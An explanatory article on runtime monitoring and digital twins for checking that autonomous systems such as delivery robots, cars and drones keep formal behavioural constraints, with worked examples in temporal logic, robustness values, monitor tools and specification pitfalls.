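# Runtime monitoring and digital twins for checking that autonomous systems stay within set limits

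## What are runtime monitors and digital twins, and why check a system after deployment?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a machine or software as it runs and checks whether it obeys a written rule. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, which engineers keep up to date with that machine's data. Both help check autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that choose their actions without step-by-step human commands. Both can be used before release, but they matter most afterwards, when developers no longer choose the situations the system faces.

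Take a delivery robot that drives along pavements and picks its own route and speed. Its makers want it always to be able to stop before it hits something. To make that checkable they write a behavioural constraint, a rule about what the system may or must do over time: until the robot has parked at the customer's door, the gap to the nearest obstacle ahead must be larger than the distance the robot needs to stop. The stopping distance is school physics. With speed v, a delay τ before the brakes bite and a deceleration a once they do, the robot needs

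d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, that comes to 1.05 metres.

While the robot drives, its software records the speed and the measured gap several times a second. This time-ordered record is called the trace, and the monitor reads it as it grows. Suppose a bicycle stands three metres ahead and the robot keeps its speed. The monitor's output, called the verdict, is at first "not yet decided", because the robot has not broken the rule but still could. After one second the gap is 1.5 metres and the verdict is the same. After 1.4 seconds the gap is 0.9 metres and the verdict becomes "violated". It stays "violated" even if the robot swerves and misses the bicycle, because the rule was about being able to stop, and a later swerve can't undo the breach. If the robot instead parks without any breach, the verdict becomes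 "satisfied" and stays so whatever the robot does next.

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". They say a good monitor must be impartial, which means that it withholds a final verdict while some continuation of the trace could still lead to a different one. It must also anticipate, which means that it gives a verdict as soon as every continuation leads to the same one. A monitor limited to "true" and "false" cannot do both. One second into the bicycle run, a fraction of a second before the breach, it would have to report "true", and Leucker and Schallhart call such results misleading. If a rule has no end point, such as "never exceed two metres per second", a monitor can never give the verdict "satisfied" while the robot is still in service, so the absence of an alarm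 means only that the robot has not broken the rule so far.

*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes building such a monitor in three steps: specifying the behaviour, generating the monitor from that specification, and connecting it to the running system. The specification is usually written in an unambiguous formal language. A monitor can only check rules about data that engineers choose to record, so if the trace holds speed and distance but no brake temperature, it can't check a rule about brake temperature.

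### Proof, testing and watching the actual run

Engineers use two older methods, testing and model checking, to check a system before release. Model checking is an automatic form of proof and gives a stronger guarantee than testing can. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a constraint. The tool negates the constraint and converts the result into a small state machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the constraint. It then runs this state machine alongside the model to see whether the model can produce such a run. If it cannot, no run of the model breaks the constraint, however long or unusual.

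The proof covers only the model, and the real machine may behave slightly differently. Engineers simplify the model because the number of states that the tool may have to visit explodes as the model grows. The model of the delivery robot contains a braking figure of 1.5. If wet leaves halve that figure, the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop instead of 1.05, and it may hit the bicycle even though the proof is correct. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Muzy (2026) writes that, for machines that couple software to physical processes, formal verification mostly applies to closed systems, whose behaviour the model is assumed to determine completely, and that it rests on assumptions engineers fix when they write the specification.

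Testing can put the real robot on a real pavement with leaves on it. The testers choose a set of situations, run the system through them and compare what it does with what it should do. They miss any situation they did not choose. This is a severe problem for cars because dangerous situations are rare. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, argues that adding test mileage is an inefficient way to demonstrate safety in rare events, and that many of the relevant cases (a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, a sensor failing, a slippery road) are hard to collect in quantity and unsafe to stage. Simulation makes these cases easy to produce and repeat, but someone still has to think of them.

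Runtime verification, the discipline that studies and builds monitors, checks only the run that is happening. In Leucker and Schallhart's account, model checking tests whether every run the model can produce belongs to the set of runs the constraint allows, while runtime verification tests whether one finite sequence of observations belongs to that set. Checking one sequence is much easier. For the non-deterministic automata common in this field, it is NLOGSPACE-complete, while checking all runs is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on large inputs. The monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can check a black box, such as a purchased navigation module whose source code the robot's makers have never seen, provided that the module's outputs appear in the trace.

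The drawback of runtime monitoring is limited coverage, where coverage is the share of relevant constraints, signals and situations that the checks reach. *Runtime Monitoring*, a guide from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), notes that monitoring does not generate the situations in which a system might fail, so engineers often pair it with methods that do. A monitor also cannot generalise from its observations. When a model checker reaches the same state twice, this shows that the system can repeat that loop forever. Observing the same speed and gap twice with a monitor shows very little, because the rest of the robot's internal state may have changed in between.

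Leucker and Schallhart do allow that monitoring is complete in one sense. If engineers leave the monitor in the finished product, they are "testing forever", because it checks every run that happens. This is an improvement over testing that ends at release. But in the bicycle example, the monitor reports the breach only as it happens, when the report may be useful only to investigators.

Engineers accept this trade-off mostly because testing and proof leave a gap for autonomous systems that more work before release does not close. Part of the gap comes from the surroundings, since nobody has a precise description of a city pavement. Without one, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, engineers cannot test the system adequately, and they can complete a proof only by making assumptions about the environment, which they should then check at runtime. Checking assumptions is a more modest use of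 a monitor than checking the robot's behaviour, and possibly a more valuable one. A monitor that computes stopping distance with the dry-pavement figure will be wrong on wet leaves, just as the proof was. But it can also compare the deceleration the brakes deliver on each stop with the 1.5 in the formula, and report when that figure no longer holds. *X-by-Construction Meets Runtime Verification* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2022) describes work on drones in which monitors check the assumptions behind a flight plan computed in advance.

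The rest of the gap comes from the system itself. When a component has learned its behaviour from data, there is no design document from which to derive a faithful model, and the behaviour may change again as the component processes more data. ter Beek and colleagues consider correctness from design time onwards difficult, "if not impossible", to achieve for systems with such components. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) adds imperfect perception and the unpredictable behaviour that can arise when modules interact, though each may look sound by itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a survey of available techniques, therefore places some verification at runtime, for cases where no adequate model exists at design time.

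Engineers still need proofs and tests, because a fault does less harm if they find it before deployment and redesign the system. Where safety or security is at stake, Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even properties that engineers have already proved or tested, as a second check.

### Monitors that report and monitors that intervene

Runtime verification, in the strict sense, only detects violations. A passive monitor on the delivery robot logs the violation or alerts a remote operator, and the robot keeps driving as before. An enforcing monitor blocks a command, applies the brakes or hands control to another program. Ter Beek and colleagues describe one example, a "shield" that blocks any action carrying too high a risk of a safety violation within the next few steps.

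Bartocci and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed line between "runtime monitoring" and "runtime verification", and that some researchers reserve "monitoring" for the kind that interacts with the system, although the word suggests passive observation. It is safer to ask whether a given monitor can change what the machine does next. If it can, its errors can make the machine act wrongly. A false alarm from a passive monitor wastes a minute of an operator's time, but the same alarm from a monitor that can intervene may stop a robot in the middle of a pedestrian crossing. Ter Beek and colleagues raise the related question of how anyone can be sure that a system corrected after a detected failure is better than the old one.

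### What counts as a digital twin

The idea of the digital twin came from manufacturing. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) traces it to a slide titled "Conceptual Ideal for PLM" that Grieves showed to industry at the University of Michigan in 2002. PLM is product lifecycle management, the practice of tracking a product from design to disposal. The slide showed a real space, a virtual space, a link carrying data from the real to the virtual, and another carrying information back. Grieves first called this the Mirrored Spaces Model and later the Information Mirroring Model, and the name "digital twin" came from Vickers.

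The term "digital twin" surfaced around 2010 at NASA, where Vickers worked, during a technology planning exercise he helped to lead, according to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). NASA's twin was a detailed, probabilistic simulation of one vehicle that used sensor readings and fleet history to "mirror the life of its flying twin". *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*, a 2012 paper by Glaessgen and Stargel, explains why the agency wanted one. Certification relied largely on statistics about materials and on the assumption that test conditions were similar to flight conditions. Future vehicles would be lighter and face higher loads, which would make that assumption less reliable. Software engineers use monitors because of much the same gap between testing and operation.

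The number of definitions of a digital twin has since grown. Under Grieves and Vickers' ambitious definition, a twin "fully describes" a product, from the atomic level up to its overall geometry. The National Academies' definition requires less detail but a closer connection to the physical system. Their twin mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Its level of detail should fit the decision it supports, and information has to flow in both directions between the twin and its physical counterpart.

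That last condition is the basis of the most common way to sort twins from their relatives, which comes from Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a car:

| Name | Automated data flow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | None | A design drawing of the car on a computer |
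| Digital shadow | From the machine to its virtual copy | The dashboard display of speed and mileage |
| Digital twin | In both directions | A virtual copy whose changes also change the car |

The scheme gives odd results for safety checking when applied strictly. Suppose a virtual copy of the delivery robot follows it all day and warns a human operator, who then slows the robot down. The copy is a shadow under the scheme because nothing flows back to the robot automatically. The National Academies would accept it as a twin because they allow the return path to go through a person. This difference resembles the one between passive and enforcing monitors. The National Academies' looser definition is more useful for checking whether the robot stays within its limits.

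Many things sold as twins don't meet even the loose definition. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on true twins in manufacturing and more on models and shadows. McGowan, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Agency Working Group on Engineering Complex Systems, Targeted Action Group Report*, a US government document, complain that many people apply the label to ordinary high-fidelity simulations, "out of ignorance or self-serving purposes". *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) explains that its system is a shadow but still calls it a twin. A practical test is whether data from the particular machine update the model. A simulation of a robot as designed may be excellent, but it contains no information about how worn one robot's brake pads are.

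### The twin's three jobs

Before release, engineers can use the twin as a test bench. Grieves and Vickers note that a rocket exploding on the launch pad destroys the pad, while a virtual pad can be recreated at almost no cost. Engineers can therefore vary the conditions across their whole range and look for failures that nobody predicted, although Grieves and Vickers concede that a complex system has too many combinations to test them all. The physical product may not exist yet. They call its virtual version a "digital twin prototype", but under the data-flow scheme it is only a model. Liu's proposed test bench for automated driving fits the term "digital twin" better. It rebuilds scenes from recorded traffic, runs the driving software through them and adds each collision or near miss to its library as a case for later tests.

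Once the machine is in use, the twin can run alongside it as a reference. It receives the same commands, computes what a healthy machine would do and compares the result with the measurements. If the twin of the delivery robot stops in about a metre and the robot takes 1.8 metres, something is wrong with the brakes, the pavement or the twin. Because the twin can be wrong, it is of little use as a reference unless tests can show when it is. Grieves and Vickers give a simpler example of the same comparison, in which a fire door has a sensor and a computer raises an alarm if the door is open when it should be shut.

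The third job is forecasting. The twin simulates ahead from the machine's present state and produces a trace of predicted behaviour, which a monitor can check like any other trace. Grieves and Vickers call this "front-running" and had in mind human operators who must make sense of a developing crisis. The time available for a forecast varies widely. The National Academies mention both engine twins, which engineers update after each flight and use to plan maintenance, and real-time vehicle control. The delivery robot, three metres from the bicycle, has 1.3 seconds before it breaks its constraint, so a forecast has to arrive early enough for the robot to slow down in time.

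## How is a behavioural constraint written so that a monitor can decide it?

The delivery robot's rule was first written in English: "Until the robot has parked, the gap ahead must be larger than the stopping distance." One engineer might think this requires the robot to park eventually, while another might think the robot can drive indefinitely as long as it keeps its distance. A program needs a single reading, so engineers translate rules into a temporal logic, a formal language with a few symbols for order and time, in which every formula has exactly one meaning.

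### Putting events in order

The basic language of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "parked" or "gap larger than stopping distance". Engineers combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→), and use three main operators to refer to later moments:

- □p, read "always p", means that p holds now and at every later moment.
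- ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

The robot's rule becomes (gap > d) U parked. The operator U ("until") requires the second condition to become true, so the robot has to park, which settles the argument between the two engineers. An engineer who prefers the looser reading can use "weak until", which drops that requirement. The same operators work for software agents, with conditions on tool calls instead of distances.

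Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2023) give examples for unmanned aircraft in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. They write the rule that an aircraft must not receive a dangerous command until it reaches 200 metres as ¬dangerous_cmd U (alt ≥ 200 m), where U means "until". For a flight to waypoint G through A and then B, they write (¬B U A) ∧ (¬G U B), which means the aircraft must not reach B before A, or G before B.

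Plain LTL has no clock. An aircraft under orders to land satisfies ◇land even if it lands next year. Mission-time LTL, a variant for flights and other tasks of limited length, adds a window to each operator, so ◇[0,30] land means landing within 30 time steps. Schirmer and colleagues use it for a flight rule of NASA's SwiftUAS, an electric experimental aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. After a takeoff command, the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds:

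□(cmd = takeoff → ◇[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

### Adding measured quantities

A monitor for that formula checks only whether the aircraft is above 600 feet, so a miss of one foot gives the same result as a miss of 500. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measured values. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time window [a,b], counted from the present moment. □[a,b] φ means that φ holds throughout the window, and ◇[a,b] φ means that φ holds at least once in it. φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from now until then.

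Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, give a typical rule for a heating process. During the next 100 minutes, whenever the temperature T exceeds 100 degrees, it must fall below 90 within five minutes:

□[0,100] (T > 100 → ◇[0,5] (T < 90))

If the temperature passes 100 degrees in the last of those minutes, the monitor needs five more minutes of data to reach a final verdict. The formula therefore has a horizon of 105 minutes, which is the longest the monitor could have to wait. Engineers can calculate the horizon from the formula alone, before the system runs. The horizon also determines how much memory the monitor needs.

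Some sensible rules can't be written in STL. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, give the example of a signal that must return to its earlier value within ten time units of a disturbance. To check this, the monitor has to store the earlier value and compare later ones with it, but STL cannot name a value. Chalupa and colleagues use a richer logic that can, and identify a part of it that a monitor can still check efficiently during a run.

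### By how much does the system keep the rule?

Because STL keeps the numbers, a monitor can compute a robustness value as well as a yes or no. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative value means that it violates it, and the size gives the margin. The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
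| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| if φ, then ψ | the larger of the value of "not φ" and the value of ψ |
| □[a,b] φ | the minimum of φ's value over the window |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the maximum of φ's value over the window |

Most of the table follows from a few choices. "Always" joins every moment with "and", so the worst moment sets the value, which is why the table uses a minimum. "Eventually" joins them with "or", so the best moment sets the value. "If φ, then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", because the rule is broken only when φ is true and ψ is false. For "φ until ψ", the monitor considers each moment in the window at which the wait could end. For each one, it takes the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it, then keeps the largest result.

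Schirmer and colleagues report that Toyota also uses the robustness value during development, to search for failures in simulation. A search program changes the conditions from one simulated drive to the next to lower the value, until it turns negative, which means the car has broken the rule. With only a yes-or-no result, all successful drives would score the same, and the program could not determine which changes bring the car closer to breaking the rule.

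### A worked example: following distance

How far should a car stay behind the one in front? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, answered this with a formula that is part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their formula assumes a bad case. The leading car brakes as hard as it can. The follower needs a response time τ to react and may even be accelerating during it, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is the distance the follower covers minus the distance the leader covers:

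d_min = v_r τ + ½ a τ² + (v_r + a τ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time, b is the least braking the rear car will apply, and B is the hardest braking the front car will apply. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during its response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² (b), while the leader brakes at 8 m/s² (B). The follower covers 7.75 metres while reacting and 32 metres while braking, and the leader covers 14.06 metres before it stops. The safe gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.69 metres.

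In this example, the follower's sensors measure gaps of 30, 27, 24.7 and 26 metres, one second apart. A real monitor would recompute the safe gap at each sample, because the speeds change slightly whenever the gap does. For simplicity, the example keeps the safe gap fixed and assumes the measurements are accurate. Subtracting the safe gap leaves margins of 4.31, 1.31, −0.99 and 0.31 metres. For the rule "always keep the safe gap", □[0,3] (gap > d_min), the robustness value is the smallest margin, −0.99. The follower therefore broke the rule by about one metre, even though the gap recovered in the last second.

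A slightly different rule reverses the verdict. Suppose the engineer allows short lapses and requires only that the gap be safe again within two seconds:

□[0,3] (gap < d_min → ◇[0,2] (gap > d_min))

At the third sample the premise is true, so "not φ" has the value −0.99. One second later the gap is safe by 0.31 metres, so the conclusion has a value of at least 0.31. The rule's value at the third sample is the larger of the two, so it is also at least 0.31. At the other three samples the gap was already safe, and the value is again at least 0.31. The same trace now satisfies the rule by at least 0.31 metres.

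RSS itself is closer to this second kind of rule. Another car can cut in and make the gap unsafe through no fault of the follower, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge the follower by its response. During the response time it may accelerate by no more than a, and after that it must brake by at least b for as long as the gap remains unsafe. For a moving car, the braking part looks like this in STL:

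□(□[0,0.5] (gap < d_min) → ◇[0.5,0.5] (braking ≥ 4))

A different problem with this formula is that it mixes units. Suppose the gap is half a metre too short throughout the half second and the follower then brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4. "Not φ" is worth −0.5 and the conclusion is worth −1, so the robustness value is −0.5, the larger of the two. But the first number is in metres and the second in metres per second squared, so comparing them makes no physical sense. Chalupa and colleagues point out that standard STL robustness has this weakness whenever a formula mixes units. The negative sign still correctly shows that the constraint was violated. To make the size of the value meaningful, engineers can first divide each quantity by its normal operating range.

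The constants in the formula matter as much as its structure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who responds properly never hits the car in front if the leader never brakes harder than B. But the follower cannot know how hard the leader can brake. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap grows to 28.5 metres, and the example's second sample, at 27 metres, was unsafe even though the monitor gave it a comfortable positive margin. If the engineer sets B to infinity to avoid all risk, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary. The safe gap becomes 39.75 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the constants, with different values for wet or icy roads.

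### Updating the verdict with every sample

The simplest monitor stores the whole trace and re-evaluates the formula whenever a sample arrives, which takes longer as the trace grows. Practical monitors keep only the data that could affect later verdicts.

Thomsen and colleagues' tool, mstlo, turns the formula into a tree, with the sensor comparisons at the bottom and the outermost operator at the top. Each operator stores its recent inputs and passes its results up the tree. The tool computes "always" as a minimum over a sliding window and "eventually" as a maximum.

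A monitor checking "always" over a window of three samples tracks the lowest margin in the window. With the margins from the car example, it first stores 4.31. When 1.31 arrives, it discards 4.31, because the newer value is lower and will stay in the window longer, so 4.31 can never be the minimum again. When −0.99 arrives, it discards 1.31 for the same reason. When 0.31 arrives, it keeps both −0.99 and 0.31, because 0.31 could become the minimum once −0.99 leaves the window. The oldest stored value is always the current minimum. Each sample is added and removed once, so the average work per sample is the same for a window of ten samples as for one of 5,000. The store never holds more values than the window.

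A monitor that gives only yes-or-no verdicts is simple enough to build into a chip. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents such a design for a logic much like mission-time LTL. It does not compute robustness values. The monitor holds a queue with one cell for each recent moment, and each cell contains "true", "false" or "maybe". For the rule that the gap must be safe within three steps, each new moment enters the queue as "maybe". If the gap is safe now, every "maybe" from the last three steps and the present one becomes "true", because the gap has become safe within the time allowed. If the gap is unsafe, only the oldest "maybe" changes, to "false", because its time has run out. The queue stays the same length however long the system runs. In synthesis and simulation, a version for 16 basic statements took up 0.55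 square millimetres and ran at 1.25 gigahertz, fast enough to process 1.25 billion observations per second.

Waiting for the horizon to pass is often too slow, so a monitor can instead report the range that must contain the final robustness value. After two samples of the car example, the value of □[0,3] (gap > d_min) can't be higher than 1.31, but it could still be far lower. After the third sample it can't be higher than −0.99. The whole range is then negative, so the monitor can report a violation one second before the window closes. Ranges take much longer to compute than plain robustness values. Thomsen and colleagues timed mstlo on a laptop with a rule that nests a 100-second "eventually" inside a 1,000-second "always", at one sample per second. A plain value took 0.29 microseconds per sample and a range took 469 microseconds. For an "until" with a 1,000-second window, a range took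 2.7 milliseconds per sample, which limits the monitor to about 370 samples per second. A monitor that gives only early yes-or-no verdicts took 1.1 microseconds on the same "until" rule.

### Tools that build monitors

Engineers usually write only the constraint, and a tool generates the monitor that does this bookkeeping. Some tools accept constraints written in temporal logic, and others accept stream equations, which compute new data streams from the sensor streams, much as a spreadsheet computes new columns from old ones.

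| Tool | What the engineer writes | What the tool provides |
|---|---|---|
| mstlo | STL formulas | Yes-or-no verdicts, robustness values or ranges, in Rust and Python programs |
| R2U2 | Mission-time LTL formulas and a Bayesian network | Verdicts, and an estimate of the system's health based on them, on a reprogrammable chip or in software |
| RTLola | Stream equations with alarm conditions | Statistics and alarms, in software or on a reprogrammable chip, with a memory limit calculated in advance for many rules |
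| Copilot (NASA) | Stream equations | C code with constant running time and memory use |
| TeSSLa | Stream equations | Monitors for robots that run on ROS, a widely used robot software framework |

Stream equations suit rules about statistics. In RTLola, Schirmer and colleagues need three lines to compute a drone's average altitude over each second and raise an alarm if two successive averages differ by more than five metres. In LTL, the same rule would be just "always altitude_varies_little", and another program would have to work out whether altitude_varies_little is true. Because stream equations can express more, they can lose the memory guarantee. A monitor can update an average from a few stored numbers, but a median over a time window requires storing every reading in the window. If a rule creates a new timer for each waypoint that an operator adds during the flight, its memory use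 cannot be known in advance.

Few studies compare the speed of these tools. Thomsen and colleagues compared mstlo with RTAMT, an older Python library for STL. Through its own Python interface, mstlo processed each sample 10 to 13 times faster than RTAMT's faster version on most rules, and about 50 times faster on the "until" rule. Part of the gap probably comes from RTAMT's heavier use of Python, as they acknowledge. Either tool is fast enough for most robots, because even RTAMT's 218 microseconds per sample on the "until" rule would allow more than 4,000 samples per second. Memory limits and the form of the output are probably better reasons to choose one tool over another.

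*Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns an STL formula into a monitor written in Lustre, the programming language of the system itself. An industrial version of Lustre is common in aviation software. The monitor runs in step with the controller. Engineers can also give it to a model checker before release, so that they prove and monitor the same rule.

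### Rules that no monitor can settle

Kenwright and colleagues use the same three verdicts as the delivery robot's monitor, but call them "true", "false" and "unknown". They tested their monitors on a simulated car following another that makes an emergency stop. One rule was □[2,6] (◇[1,4] (gap ≥ 6 m)), with time counted in half-second ticks. It requires that, for each tick from 2 to 6, the gap is at least 6 m at some point one to four ticks later. The rule's horizon is ten ticks, but the verdict changed from "unknown" to "true" at tick 7, because by then the requirement had been met for every tick from 2 to 6 and later readings could not change the result.

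A final verdict must hold for every continuation of the trace, but a monitor can't check infinitely many continuations, so it evaluates the parts of the formula and combines their verdicts. An "and" becomes false as soon as one part is false, an "or" becomes true as soon as one part is true, and anything that still depends on an unknown part remains unknown. This method never gives a wrong verdict, but it can give one later than necessary. For example, "The gap will be safe within five ticks, or it won't" is true from the start, but the monitor reports "unknown" until one of the two parts is settled.

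A monitor can't decide some other rules from any finite trace, however long. Suppose the delivery robot may ask a remote operator for help, and the rule is "every request is eventually answered", or □(request → ◇answer). A request that has gone unanswered for an hour may still be answered, so the monitor can't report a violation. It can't report that the rule holds either, because even if the operator has answered every request so far, the next one may go unanswered forever. The monitor therefore reports "unknown" for as long as it runs.

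Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, and later Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, turned this observation into a test of whether a rule can be monitored. Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), explains the test using three kinds of finite trace. A good prefix shows that the rule is satisfied whatever happens next, and a bad prefix shows that it is violated whatever happens next. After an ugly prefix, no further observation can show either. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The request rule is not monitorable, because every finite trace is an ugly prefix for it.

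If the rule has a deadline, as in □(request → ◇[0,30] answer), the monitor can report a definite violation when a request goes unanswered for 30 seconds. It can still never confirm the rule, because "always" has no end point. If the engineer also limits "always" to one working shift, the monitor can reach either verdict. mstlo accepts only formulas with such limits on every temporal operator. Someone has to choose each limit, however, and 30 seconds may be the wrong choice, a risk that "eventually" avoids because it sets no number.

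Schirmer describes a compromise with four verdicts for cases where nobody can justify a deadline. The monitor reports "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" when none is. An operator can act on these verdicts as long as nobody mistakes them for final results.

Some constraints can also be checked only by comparing traces. Suppose that a robot's route must not reveal what it is carrying. A single trip to a pharmacy can't show a breach, but two trips under identical conditions can, if the robot carried different parcels and took different routes. Computer scientists call a constraint on sets of traces a hyperproperty, and many privacy and security rules are hyperproperties. To check this one, a monitor has to store earlier traces, or collect them from other robots, and compare them with the current one. The monitor can find a breach but never rule one out, because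 a pair of trips that hasn't happened yet might show one.

### From requirements to formulas

Somebody has to decide which rules to write in the first place. An unmanned aircraft has hundreds of things worth checking, and engineers who monitor each part separately can easily lose sight of the whole. Schirmer and colleagues therefore arrange the rules in a hierarchy of five levels. They took the lower three from existing guidelines for developing civil aircraft and added two for autonomy:

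| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The limits within which any mission must stay | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds |
| Mission | Whether the aircraft is achieving its task, and still can | The aircraft flies to G by way of A and then B |
| Aircraft | Whether the systems work together | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
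| System | Whether related components agree | Acceleration added up over one second matches the change in speed |
| Item | A single component | The laser scanner delivers a value every second |

The top level exists because an operation can be safe even if the aircraft isn't. Schirmer and colleagues imagine a drone that fails and crashes once in every thousand hours. The aircraft is unsafe, but the operation may be acceptable if the drone flies only over empty land. Safety then depends mostly on the rule that keeps it there. DLR has flight-tested a monitor for such a rule. The monitor is written in RTLola and runs on a chip aboard DLR's superARTIS drone. Schirmer says that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have used the hierarchy in their own flight tests.

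The hierarchy helps engineers notice missing rules, but they still have to write each rule as a formula in a formal language, which engineers are not usually taught to do. Schirmer and colleagues list this lack of training as a drawback of formal languages, along with mostly academic tools and the lack of a single language that covers every kind of rule. The usual alternative is to write the monitor by hand in an ordinary programming language. They compare the two methods on a rule that the altimeter must show three rising readings in a row within one second of a command to climb. The formal version, written in RTLola, takes six lines, while the handwritten sketch takes 41.

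The handwritten sketch also contains a mistake. Its variable for whether the last three readings were rising is overwritten with every new reading and checked only at the end of the one-second period. An aircraft that climbs at once and then levels off therefore sets off an alarm, even though it obeyed the rule. The RTLola version cancels the alarm as soon as three rising readings arrive. This small mistake is typical of what goes wrong when people manage timers and stored values by hand.

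### A correct monitor of a wrong rule

A formal language prevents that kind of mistake, but a formula can still omit a requirement. In the formula for the flight to waypoint G, (¬B U A) ∧ (¬G U B), each half correctly forbids a wrong order, but neither requires the aircraft to reach G. An aircraft that passes A, then B, and then turns for home satisfies the formula. In the 2025 thesis, Schirmer writes the same requirement with a third clause that makes the aircraft go to G.

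Improving the monitor would not have exposed the omission. RTLola can generate a program with a proof that it does exactly what the specification describes, but the proof would hold for the incomplete formula as well as for the complete one. People still have to judge whether the formula expresses what they intended, and a mistake there is hard to notice because a monitor that misses a violation raises no alarm, just as when the system is behaving well.

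Conditional rules are especially prone to failing unnoticed when the names in a formula don match those in the software. If the SwiftUAS software labels its command "take-off" and the formula refers to "takeoff", the premise is never true. The formula therefore always holds, and the monitor reports no violation however slowly the aircraft climbs. This is worse than having no monitor, because the engineers would then at least know that the climb was not being checked.

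Experts make such mistakes in real projects. Schirmer built a tool called SpecVerifier to check monitor specifications. An engineer states what the monitor may assume about its inputs and what its outputs must guarantee, and the tool tries to prove that the specification meets those guarantees under those assumptions. When Schirmer applied it to existing avionics specifications, it found critical bugs that nobody had known about.

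Language models can now do much of the translation from English into temporal logic. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested models on instructions for robots and counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended LTL formula. Claude Opus 5.5 got 97% right for commands to a mine rover, 91% for a robot that visits places and carries objects, and 74% for sentences that call for deeply nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of it on all three. The benchmarks use LTL and contain tasks for robots to carry out, so the results may be different for safety rules with numbers and deadlines.

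Those models run in data centres. For robots without a connection, Schön and colleagues built a small translator that answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence, such as whether it names a place to avoid, and assembles the formula from the answers. It translated 95% of the rover commands correctly and took little more than a second for each on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its output is always a valid formula, but Schön and colleagues note that the formula can still have the wrong meaning. Such a mistake may be harder to catch than one that makes a program stop with an error.

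In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) point out that people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell whether a formula matches a requirement. They ask the model that wrote the formula to explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and they discuss a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. The timeline is probably safer, because a model that has misread the requirement may well repeat the misreading in its explanation.

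Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, would have language models propose rules, people vet them, and formal tools build the monitors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that a generated specification should be checked to confirm that its syntax is correct, its data types are consistent, it can be satisfied, each part traces back to a requirement, and it agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

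The incomplete waypoint formula would pass nearly all of these checks. It is well formed, an aircraft can satisfy it, and every successful flight on record does. Only the comparison with the requirement would reveal that G is missing, and only if done carefully. An easy additional check is to invent a flight that is plainly wrong, such as one that turns back after B, and see whether the monitor reports a violation. Kenwright and colleagues provide a tool for this that lets the user edit a trace by hand and see how the verdict changes. They also tightened two of their own rules until the simulated systems could no longer satisfy them, and both monitors reported the violation.

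## What if the monitor's view of the world is wrong or incomplete?

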